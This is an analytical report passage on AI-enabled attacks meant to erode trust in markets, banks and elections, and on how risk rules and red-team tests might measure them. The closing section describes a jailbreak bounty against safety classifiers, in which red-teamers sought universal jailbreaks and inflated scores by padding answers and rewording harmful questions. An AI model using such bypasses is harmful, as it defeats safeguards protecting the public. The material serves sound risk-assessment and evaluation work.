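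To detect lost trust, researchers need to look at how investors treat honest news after a hoax, because the share price on the day won't show it. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, by Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner, examines what happened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revealed that companies had paid for misleading articles on investment websites. Small investors then traded less in response to articles on those sites, including the legitimate ones. The people behind the misleading articles wanted money, and the damage to trust came when the SEC exposed them. This is the best evidence I know of that a market falsehood can have a lasting effect on trust.

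### Which laws require a profit motive

The law is better equipped than surveillance to deal with a liar who doesn't trade. Section 1041E covers statements that are false in a material particular or materially misleading, and that are likely to make people trade or to move a price. It applies if the person knew the statement was false, should have known, or didn't care whether it was true. Profit is irrelevant to guilt, although the lack of it clearly helped Moylan at sentencing.

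American law is more of a patchwork. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, covers false statements about facts that matter to investors, made in connection with buying or selling securities. Prosecutors or the SEC must show that the liar intended to deceive (most courts also accept recklessness), but not that the liar traded. The wire fraud statute is narrower because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2020, the Supreme Court threw out the fraud convictions of officials who had closed lanes at a bridge to punish a mayor, because they hadn't been trying to obtain money or property.

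The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people from spreading false signals about the price of a financial instrument if they knew or should have known that the signals were false, whether or not anyone profited. The accompanying directive, which sets the minimum that member states must treat as a crime, covers only cases where the person who spread the information gained an advantage or profit for themselves or someone else. Member states may go further, so a hoaxer with no financial interest could face a regulator's fine in one country and prison in another.

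| Law | What the liar must have known or intended | Is a profit motive or gain required? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 1041E | Knew, ought to have known or didn't care that it was false | No |
| US, Rule 10b-5 | Intended to deceive, or in most courts was reckless | No |
| US, section 9(a)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act | Aimed to induce trading, with reason to believe the statement false | No, but it covers only brokers, dealers and people buying or selling the security |
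| US, wire fraud | Intended to defraud | Yes, the scheme must aim at money or property |
| EU, Market Abuse Regulation | Knew or ought to have known that it was false | No |
| EU, minimum standard for crimes | Acted intentionally | Yes, somebody must gain |

Prosecutors can also bring charges outside market law. When the United States charged two suspected members of the Syrian Electronic Army in 2016, the charges included computer intrusion and a hoax about a terrorist attack. Regulators can pursue those who repeat false information. A false press release in 2016 made shares in the French construction company Vinci fall by about 18%, and France's regulator later fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing it. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million.

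None of these laws makes destroying trust an element of the offence, so a court has little need to establish whether the defendant wanted to do so. The shortage of convictions for attacking trust is therefore weak evidence that such attempts are rare. The laws do require a falsehood, so they do not cover an investor who bets against a company and then publishes accurate evidence of fraud.

Market law also may not cover a rumour about a bank. The EU regulation protects traded instruments, so it might not apply to a lie about a small credit union with no traded shares or bonds, even if many savers queued to withdraw their money.

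### Attackers who want a currency to fail

The attackers described so far used financial markets to make a point about something else. Bitcoin offers a clearer model of an attacker who wants a financial system itself to fail. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who planned to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold would be worth more.

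Bitcoin relies on computers known as miners, rather than a bank, to record payments. Miners compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of payments to a shared record and receives new bitcoins. Everyone treats the longest chain of blocks as the true record. Someone who controls more than half of the computing power can therefore build a longer chain than everyone else and rewrite recent payments, for example to spend the same coin twice.

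This is a bad way to steal. The thief has to outspend all the other miners for as long as the attack lasts, and once people notice, they stop accepting bitcoins, so the stolen ones lose their value. Kroll and colleagues thought a thief was very unlikely to recover the cost. But the loss of value deters only attackers who want bitcoins to stay valuable.

A 2013 analysis suggests three kinds of attackers who might want to destroy Bitcoin. A government might want to stop illegal trade, a protest movement might object to the currency, and a speculator might have bet on its price falling. The analysis considered governments the most plausible, because a protest movement couldn't afford the attack and nobody could place a large enough bet. Exchanges have since opened large markets in Bitcoin futures, so the speculator is a more serious possibility now, though one whose trades investigators could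 find.

Their model has two players. Auric gains A if the currency is destroyed. Bond represents everyone who uses the currency, which is worth B to him. Bond first chooses an amount C to pay miners. Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more than C, and he does so if A is greater than C. Bond can prevent the attack by setting C equal to A, in effect taxing users by the amount Auric would gain, but this is worth doing only if A is less than B.

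Bond usually won't know A. Suppose he thinks every value from zero to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is below half of B, he does best by paying the maximum, and the currency is safe. If the maximum is higher, he does best by paying half of B and accepting some risk.

| Highest A that Bond thinks possible (illustrative, with B = 100) | What Bond pays miners | Chance the currency survives, as Bond sees it |
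|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 80 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% |

Auric can move Bond from the top row to the bottom without attacking, by making people believe that a very determined enemy exists. This is perception hacking applied to money, and Kroll and colleagues point out that such a bluff could start a death spiral. Frightened users sell and the price falls, so the miners' reward is worth less and some miners stop mining. This makes an attack cheaper and frightens more users.

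Budish (2019), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, explains why this weakness is hard to remove. Payments to miners must be large compared with the one-off gain from an attack. In an invented example where miners receive $200,000 for each block, matching their computing power for ten blocks costs about $2 million, which deters a theft worth $1 million but not one worth $2 billion. To deter the larger theft, users would have to pay miners a thousand times as much, every ten minutes, indefinitely.

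In Budish's analysis, Bitcoin avoids this problem because mining machines are useless for anything else and a majority attack would amount to sabotage. Suppose an attacker needs machines costing $5 billion, which become scrap if Bitcoin collapses. A thief who could steal $2 billion would lose $3 billion overall, and so stays away. But someone who values the collapse at $6 billion comes out $1 billion ahead, because the expected collapse that makes theft unprofitable is what this attacker wants.

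Confidence may be less fragile than the theory implies. Thieves carried out majority attacks on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency, several times in 2020, and people kept trading it. If users keep trading after an attack, theft is more rewarding than Budish's escape route assumes, and sabotage is less rewarding.

Forgers of ordinary currency have had the same two motives. Early in the Second World War, German officials planned to drop forged banknotes over Britain to wreck its economy, but they later used forgeries to pay for intelligence work. The sabotage plan would have benefited if the British discovered the forgeries, while the intelligence work needed people to keep trusting British banknotes. An analyst can ask whether a safeguard that relies on people's stake in the system, such as a broker's deposit or an employee's pension, would deter someone who would happily lose that stake.

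### How a rumour can break a sound bank

Banks take deposits that people can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how this makes a bank's survival depend on what savers expect each other to do.

Imagine 100 savers who have each deposited £1,000. The bank lends out all £100,000 and will receive £110,000 when the loans are due. If it has to sell loans early, buyers pay only 70p in the pound. People who withdraw early get their £1,000 back as long as the money lasts, and those who wait share what is left at the end. (The numbers are invented, and real banks keep some cash.)

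| Savers who withdraw early | Each saver who waits receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | £1,100 |
| 10 | £1,048 |
| 17 | £1,003 |
| 18 | £997 |
| 30 | £898 |
| 70 | £0 |

A saver is better off waiting if they expect 17 or fewer people to withdraw, and better off withdrawing too if they expect 18 or more. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, so the same sound bank can survive or fail.

A rumour can cause a bank run even if nobody believes it, because a saver who knows the bank is healthy should still withdraw if they think enough other savers will. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors may keep acting on a story they know is false because part of them still treats it as true, but in a bank run, acting on such a story can be rational.

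Diamond and Dybvig's model can't predict which outcome will happen. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later found a way to predict it, originally for attacks on currencies. They assumed each person gets a slightly different impression of how healthy the institution is, and so has to guess what everyone else has seen. Under fairly general conditions, the model then has a single outcome, in which people run only if the institution's health is below some threshold. A person whose impression is right at the threshold thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to run.

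In the example, a saver with that much doubt should expect about £950 from withdrawing and £532 from waiting, and so should withdraw. If buyers would pay 99p in the pound for the loans, the saver should expect just under £1,000 from withdrawing and about £1,049 from waiting, and the rumour would probably fade. The threat model for a bank should therefore include how quickly the bank can raise cash, which may matter more than how convincing the rumour is. Deposit insurance changes the same calculation by making waiting safe.

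Some bank runs have had no attacker. In 1973, a conversation between schoolgirls on a train grew into a rumour that a small credit union in Toyokawa, Japan, was about to fail, and customers withdrew more than a billion yen.

A 2014 case from Bulgaria is closer to what an analyst of trust-destroying attackers should worry about. A week after a run closed another large bank, anonymous messages warned customers of First Investment Bank that their money wasn't safe. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) in one day. The central bank called the episode an organised attack meant to destabilise the state, and police arrested several people. The European Commission approved emergency support and the bank survived. The official account may be right, but officials who had just let one bank fail had an interest in blaming someone else. The earlier failure also gave savers a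 decent reason to believe the messages.

A bank run with an ordinary cause can easily be mistaken for an attack. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $42 billion in one day in March 2023, after a surge of Twitter posts about its problems. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) write in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, confirmed that social media manipulation influenced runs like this one. The evidence they describe is weaker than that claim. People who seemed to be depositors discussed the bank's problems and their plans to withdraw, and banks that attracted more discussion had sharper falls in their share prices. The same pattern would appear if worried customers were simply discussing a bank in real trouble, as Silicon Valley Bank was. Two of the article's authors also work for a company in this field.

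### What £10 of adverts might do

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tried to estimate how cheaply an attacker could start a bank run with AI. They used it to make fake headlines, websites and posts claiming that people's money wasn't safe, and showed examples to UK residents. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to, 60.8% in all. About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

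The study's main estimate was that £10 of social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that the researchers combined average deposits, the price of adverts and an estimate of how many people would see them. They projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267, a total of £3.3 million. If each advert reaches one person, 608 of the 1,000 would say they were likely to move their money, so the projection implies that about two-thirds of those 608 would do so.

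That rate is extraordinarily high. People often don't do what they say they will do in a survey, and these respondents had just looked closely at alarming material. The table shows the chain recalculated for lower rates, with every other step unchanged.

| Stated intentions that become withdrawals | People who withdraw, per 1,000 adverts | Deposits moved, per 1,000 adverts | Deposits moved, per £10 of adverts |
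|---|---|---|---|
| About 67% (implied by the study) | 405 | £3.3 million | Up to £1 million |
| 5% | 30 | £251,000 | Up to £75,000 |
| 1% | 6 | £50,000 | Up to £15,000 |

Even £15,000 for £10 seems too favourable to the attacker, so other steps in the calculation are probably wrong as well. Most people scroll past adverts. If only one viewer in 100 pays as much attention as a survey respondent, the last figure in the table falls to £150. The study tries to account for sharing, which raises its estimate for 1,000 adverts from £3.3 million to £10.7 million, but this adjustment also depends on people doing what they told a pollster they would do.

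For a bank, the share of its deposits that leaves matters more than the return on the attacker's £10. Suppose every customer sees the advert, all have similar balances, and 60.8% say they would move their money. If 1% of those people act, the bank loses about 0.6% of its deposits, and if 5% act, it loses about 3%. Both losses are far below the 18% tipping point in the invented example. At the study's implied rate, the bank would lose about 40% and almost certainly fail. The adverts could still start a run at the lower rates if other customers saw the first withdrawals and became frightened, or if those who left included a few large depositors, whom the study's average of £8,267 doesn't reveal.

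*Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses AI-simulated depositors to study how withdrawals spread. The depositors are shown a viral panic post, and their answers are checked against human benchmarks. Withdrawals then pass through a network of these depositors, which captures contagion that a poll of isolated individuals can't. But simulated depositors have no money to move, so measuring the size of the effect still requires evidence from real accounts.

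OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) discusses a British study as a warning about what could happen. AI had not caused a bank run when the study came out. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Harm to Businesses and Disaster Response in China* (2026) describes fakes that did harm companies, damaging their reputations and affecting their share prices, though it doesn't establish that anyone wanted to reduce trust in the market.

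Inertia currently protects banks, because moving an account is a nuisance and most people put it off. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents acting for customers could move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The experts in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, were less worried, citing technical hurdles and the same inertia. If customers hand these decisions to agents, the share of intended withdrawals that actually happen could rise well above 5%, even if people become no more gullible. A rumour might then cause a run if just a few widely used AI models treated it as true.

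## Choosing a measure of harm and a threshold

Most current rules on dangerous AI measure harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. These units help determine which attacks developers have to assess before releasing a model, so an analyst needs to know whether lost trust can be counted in them at all. A fall in belief in vote counts, unlike a bank run, doesn't leave losses that an accountant can add up.

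### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

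- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The current version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) has the same figures and the same three routes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

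Earlier drafts in both states set the casualty threshold at about 100 people and counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to New York State Senate and California State Assembly documents. The final versions refer only to property, but they include intangible property, which probably covers shares and bank deposits.

California's harm threshold may stay the same for some time. From 2027, a state department will review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports that start in 2028.

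Developers also set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares several developers' policies with the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | What counts as severe harm | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
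| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm, with no figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; novel kinds; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
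| EU Code, July 2025 | Significant harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

A bank failure that cost $20 billion would be twenty times California's financial threshold but far below OpenAI's. The EU Code gives no figure and instead asks developers to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

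### Persuasion dropped, manipulation added

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category from the first version of its framework, in December 2023, and rated its model GPT-4o a medium risk. It removed the category in April 2025, saying it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

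The same update introduced five tests for deciding which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust is hard to measure, and it does badly on the last test because an institution can try to win people back. But a bank run is close to instantaneous, so the tests don't rule out every attack on trust.

OpenAI's alternative has worked in some cases, such as when its investigators exposed a fake Russian research institute. But investigators can find misuse only after it has started, while a test before release could give some warning.

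By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional severe harm. The change must result from people's interactions with the model.

The category in the EU Code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), is wider. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an AI evaluation organisation that draws mainly on the Code, defines it as the risk that a model will help someone deliberately distort what people believe or do. The targets can be whole populations or a few people who make important decisions, and the methods can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code's objectives also mention protecting democracy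 and the rule of law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for manipulation, even after a rewrite in February 2026 and several later revisions. Version 3.4, from July, was still current in early December. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, does assess harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so the EU Code is the more likely reason the framework includes it.

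Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also changed the rules for customers, combining scattered bans on fake accounts and hidden sponsors into one section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. The section has been in force since 12 November. Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A ban like this applies to campaigns of any size, so no one has to decide how much lost trust would be severe.

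### Three test cases

Suppose attackers use AI to cause three harms. The first is a market fall like the one after the tweet from AP's hijacked account, which briefly wiped out $136.5 billion in market value. The second is a run that closes a bank and costs its shareholders and depositors $3 billion. In the third, the share of voters who believe officials count votes honestly drops from 70% to 55% and stays there for years, although the count is sound. The second and third examples are invented.

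| Harm | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market fall that reverses in minutes | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bank run | Only by certain routes | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Lasting fall in belief in vote counts | No | No | Only if the model itself changed voters' minds | Yes, in principle |

These are interpretations of the wording that no court has tested. A lawyer could argue that the market fall damaged intangible property, but investors who kept their shares had lost almost nothing six minutes later. Writing a false post isn't one of the three routes in the state laws either. A cyberattack is one, and an AI agent that hijacked the account without supervision would be carrying out a cyberattack.

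The losses from the bank run easily pass $1 billion, but the route is again a problem. If an unsupervised agent threatened to spread rumours unless the bank paid, it would be committing extortion, and the losses could count. But if it spread the same rumours to make people stop trusting banks, it probably wouldn't be committing any of the listed crimes, because it would take nothing from anyone. Neither version would fit the second route if a person directed the campaign. The drafters seem to have had in mind attackers who use violence or extract value, and an attacker who wants to destroy trust can do the same financial damage without triggering the law.

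The fall in belief involves no deaths or lost property. Google DeepMind's category covers it only if voters changed their minds while interacting with the model, but most would only be reading posts that someone else had used a model to write. The EU Code fits best, but each developer would have to decide how large a fall is unacceptable. Anthropic's phrase about destabilising global systems could describe an extreme version of this harm, but none of the four thresholds in its policy would cover it.

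To decide whether a 15-point fall in trust is serious, a developer needs a way to measure trust and a scale for judging the result, and the rules provide neither.

### What surveys can and can't measure

Survey answers, the obvious measure of trust, can also reflect how people feel about an outcome. Pew Research Center asked American voters after the 2020 and 2024 elections how well each had been run. Among Trump's voters, the share who thought the election had gone at least somewhat well rose from 21% to 93%. Among his opponents' voters, it fell from 94% to 84%. The way officials ran elections hadn't changed nearly that much, so many people were partly reporting how they felt about the result.

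Some people might also claim to distrust an election just to support their side. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair tried several ways of encouraging honest answers about fraud in the 2020 election and found little sign of this, so most people who said they believed there was fraud seem to have meant it.

Survey questions about trust are more useful when they name a specific task. People may answer "Do you trust the government?" with tax, corruption or the prime minister's personality in mind, whereas "Will officials count your vote correctly?" is about what an attacker would want them to doubt. It is better still to ask what people would do, such as whether they would accept a certified result if their candidate lost.

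Detecting a small change in trust requires a large sample. If pollsters interview 1,000 people before an incident and another 1,000 afterwards, they can't reliably distinguish a fall of four points from chance. To reduce the margin of error on the change to two points, they would need about 4,800 people in each poll. They would also have to run and pay for the first poll before the attack, when nothing seems to be wrong.

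### What people do

Behaviour is harder to fake than stated opinions, and researchers can count withdrawals, votes cast and children vaccinated, often every week and for a whole country. But people can distrust an institution and still use it. A saver with an insured deposit has little reason to leave a bank they despise, and parents who distrust a school may follow its rules because they have no other school.

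Turnout is particularly hard to interpret, because alarm about an election can bring people to the polls as well as keep them away. Jon Green and colleagues linked Twitter accounts to voter records in Georgia, which held two Senate runoffs in January 2021. People who had liked or shared posts promoting claims of fraud in the 2020 election were slightly less likely to vote in the runoffs than similar people who hadn't. Those who had engaged with posts rejecting the claims were slightly more likely to vote. A statewide turnout figure would have hidden both effects.

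The analyst also needs to know how long a change in trust lasts. One measure multiplies the size of the change by its duration. A fall of 20 points that lasts a week comes to about 0.4 point-years, and a fall of five points that lasts four years comes to 20. This measure works well enough for courts and election offices but poorly for banks, which can fail during a week-long fall in trust.

Distrust can spread to institutions that nobody attacked. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines in general. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that childhood vaccination rates then fell more in districts with more support for Islamist parties. The CIA deserved the distrust, but most of the health workers who suffered from it had no part in the operation.

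Pollsters should include an institution that the incident shouldn't affect, so they can distinguish distrust spreading between institutions from a general decline in trust. If trust falls by eight points for the election office, six for the courts and five for the fire service, most of the change probably has a broader cause than the incident.

Researchers can also measure the extra work that distrust creates. Ferrara uses the term "epistemic tax" for the work of establishing what happened and who said what once fakes are common. An election office could record the staff hours it spends answering false claims, and a court could record how often it needs an expert to authenticate a video. These measures might rise before any survey detects a change in trust.

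### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked college students how each of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. Slovic suggested that bad events are more noticeable and carry more weight, that people find bad news more believable, and that distrust reinforces itself because people avoid contact that might change their minds.

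Later studies have found the same pattern but suggest it is less general. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) asked nearly 400 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but this depended on what people already thought, and most of the sample leaned against the technology. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the imbalance also depended on the hazard and on whether people heard about a concrete event or a general policy. Slovic's bad events were mostly concrete, while many of his good ones were routine good practice, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

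The imbalance can arise without bias. In the earlier worked example, a strong institution had to stop three attacks to undo the damage from one that succeeded. Bad events are informative when honest institutions rarely suffer them, but routine good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty because dishonest institutions also behave well most of the time. The only good event in Slovic's study that had much effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down, which a dishonest operator would be unlikely to accept.

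All three studies asked people to react to information on a page. Outside such studies, trust sometimes recovers very quickly, as it did among Trump's voters in 2024. A threat model therefore shouldn't assume that lost trust is permanent, and it should include a separate estimate of recovery time, based on its own evidence.

### A severity scale

The scale below combines four measures. One of them, depth, is the percentage-point fall in the share of affected people who rely on the institution to do a specific job. The cut-offs are proposals and need testing against more cases.

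| Score | Depth | Breadth | Duration | Consequences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No measurable fall | A handful of people | Under a day | None |
| 1 | Under 5 points | One town, group or small institution | Under a month | Small changes, and the institution works normally |
| 2 | 5 to 15 points | One institution across a country | A month to two years | Many people stop relying on it, and it works with difficulty |
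| 3 | Over 15 points | Several institutions or countries | Over two years | It can't do its job, or people die as a result |

A loss of trust should be called severe if it scores 3 for consequences, or at least 2 on each of the other three measures. Only trust that the institution deserved should count. Adding up the scores instead would be a mistake, because very different harms can have the same total. A run on a small bank might score 3, 1, 1 and 3, while a lasting national suspicion of vote counts might score 2, 2, 3 and 1. Both add up to eight, but the bank needs cash within hours and the election office has years of work ahead of it. Under the recommended rule, the bank run is severe because of its consequences, and the suspicion of vote counts is severe because of its scores on the other three measures.

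The scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, is a good case to score because Britain has decades of data. In 1998, the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of twelve children, and he publicly suggested that the vaccine might be linked to autism. Later investigations found that he had misrepresented the children's histories and taken money from lawyers preparing to sue the manufacturers. He doesn't seem to have wanted to destroy trust in the health service, but his motive doesn't affect the score because the scale measures only harm.

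**Depth: 2.** In a series of surveys, the share of parents who thought the vaccine was riskier than the diseases fell from 24% in 2002 to 14% in 2006. If the lower figure is close to normal, the scare had raised the share by about ten points.

**Breadth: 2.** The scare affected the whole country, but uptake of other childhood vaccines held up fairly well.

**Duration** scores 3 because uptake of the vaccine by age two in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04 and didn't recover until the early 2010s.

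This case scores 3 for consequences. Measles stops spreading only when about 95% of people are immune. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008, when health officials declared the disease endemic again. A boy died of measles in 2006, the first such death in Britain in 14 years.

The scare counts as severe under the proposed rule, but an AI-generated version of it would fall far short of SB 53's definition. The scare killed far fewer than 50 people in Britain, developed over years and involved no weapon or cyberattack. Wakefield's share of the damage is also uncertain, because newspapers repeated the claim for years and Tony Blair, then prime minister, added to the suspicion by refusing to say whether his baby son had had the vaccine.

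The scale needs data from after the event, whereas a developer has to judge a risk beforehand. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assesses the potential harm of 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. It found that 46 had a substantive potential for specific harms, including harm to people's willingness to deal with the police and courts, and that the other 66 had little or none. It judged that 39 of the possible outcomes could affect a large part of society, compared with ten that would affect a particular group. This is a sensible way to sort cases, but nobody has shown that the 46 items did more damage than the other 66. It would help to score predictions on the same four measures and check them a year later.

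### Does lost trust belong in catastrophic-risk rules?

The best reason to count lost trust as a harm is that other disasters become deadlier when people don't believe the authorities. During the 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in two affected cities. About a quarter believed that Ebola wasn't real, and people with little trust in the authorities were less willing to accept a vaccine or seek medical care.

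A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that countries with more trust had fewer Covid infections. The researchers estimated that global infections might have been about 13% lower if trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, assuming that trust was the cause. Standard measures of pandemic preparedness didn't predict infections. An attacker who destroyed trust in a health agency before a pandemic might contribute to many more than 50 deaths, but nobody could trace those deaths to a single incident.

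Ferrara proposes treating the integrity of evidence and institutions as a harm category that applies across the others, partly because courts, elections, journalism and finance all depend on evidence that people can check. One advantage over a separate category for trust is that a developer assessing a bioweapon scenario would also have to ask whether the public would believe the health agency's instructions.

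The first objection is that a loss of trust is hard to attribute. Investigators can usually establish what caused an explosion, but trust falls for many reasons at once, and researchers still can't determine how the influence campaigns of 2016 and 2020 affected trust in elections. A developer can't reasonably be held to a limit if nobody can tell whether its model has exceeded it. Vague categories also divert staff and attention from risks that developers know how to test for.

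Critics worry more about political abuse, with good reason. In March 2022, Russia made it an offence to "discredit" its armed forces, and courts have used the law against people who told the truth about the war in Ukraine. A democratic government would find it harder to go that far, but it could press developers, in the name of safety, to make their models refuse to help people criticize the police or the election office. It might also exempt itself, even though governments can destroy trust by lying. SB 53 already excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

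The case for a smaller change is stronger. Legislators could keep the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and extend the rule to models that materially help someone deceive the public about an emergency or the safety of a bank. The $3 billion bank run would then count regardless of the attacker's goal, and a government couldn't use the rule against critics merely because its poll ratings had fallen. Legislators would still have to define deception narrowly enough to exclude honest mistakes.

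This would not cover a lasting fall in trust in vote counts, which could severely damage a democracy without killing anyone. For that harm, an assessment duty like the EU Code's seems better than a legal trigger, because a developer can publish its evidence and threshold for outsiders to dispute. A legal threshold will be much easier to justify if measurements become good enough to show what caused such a fall.

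## Designing capability evaluations and red-team exercises

A developer can publish evidence about attacks on trust only if it can test for them, but most existing tests measure whether a model helps with weapons or break-ins.

### A test built around forbidden detail

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large red-team exercise at Anthropic. The company invited 405 people to beat classifiers meant to stop the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

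Anthropic set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the red-teamer got the model to answer. To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a version of the model without safeguards and turned its answers into checklists of key information. Another model then scored each submission against the checklists. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for answers from the version without safeguards. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 over the programme.

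This pass mark suits the threat because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs accurate detail on nearly every step and can't tell which answers are wrong. In a simplified version of the researchers' calculation, someone with a 60% chance of getting each of ten necessary steps right has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right.

An attacker who wants to cause distrust needs hardly any secret information, so a checklist of such information would give evaluators little to test. The attacker also doesn't need every attempt to work. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1% chance of making the news (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is about 63%.

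The grading had a weakness that would matter more in a test of attacks on trust. The most successful red-teamers mostly exploited the grading checklist rather than defeating the classifiers. Some got the model to write very long answers that gained points through length, and others reworded a harmful question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues think the scores greatly overstate how useful many of these answers were. Graders of a weapons test should discount padding and general knowledge, but an attack on trust may consist entirely of ordinary text in large quantities, and the attacker may never need to make a request that looks harmful.

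### Six steps

The procedure below can serve for an automatic evaluation, a red-team exercise or a study with human participants.

| Step | Test for theft or weapons | Test for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the attacker's aim | Obtain money, data or instructions | Make a named group stop relying on an institution for a named task |
| 2. Choose the institution and audience | Choose a system or substance; the audience rarely matters | Choose people whose trust could fall |
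| 3. Pick the path to distrust | Technical steps, usually all necessary | An event or a false claim, then publicity, blame and loss of trust |
| 4. Set the comparison without AI | Usually a novice with internet search | A team with the same money and time, using ordinary tools |
| 5. Choose outcomes | Accuracy of the answers, or access gained | Loss of deserved trust, and what people do next |
| 6. Fix stopping rules | The red team succeeds or runs out of time | A fixed sample, or an earlier stop if material leaks or someone comes to harm |

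Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of instructions changes a red team's results in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Distrust of institutions wasn't among the harms studied, so the detailed findings may not apply to it, but the paper's advice to publish the instructions along with the results still does.

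For the election office from earlier examples, "make residents less willing to accept a correct count" is a better red-team aim than "spread disinformation", which one false post that nobody believes would satisfy. Giving a second team a broader aim is also worthwhile, in case the precise one keeps the first team from noticing an easier route.

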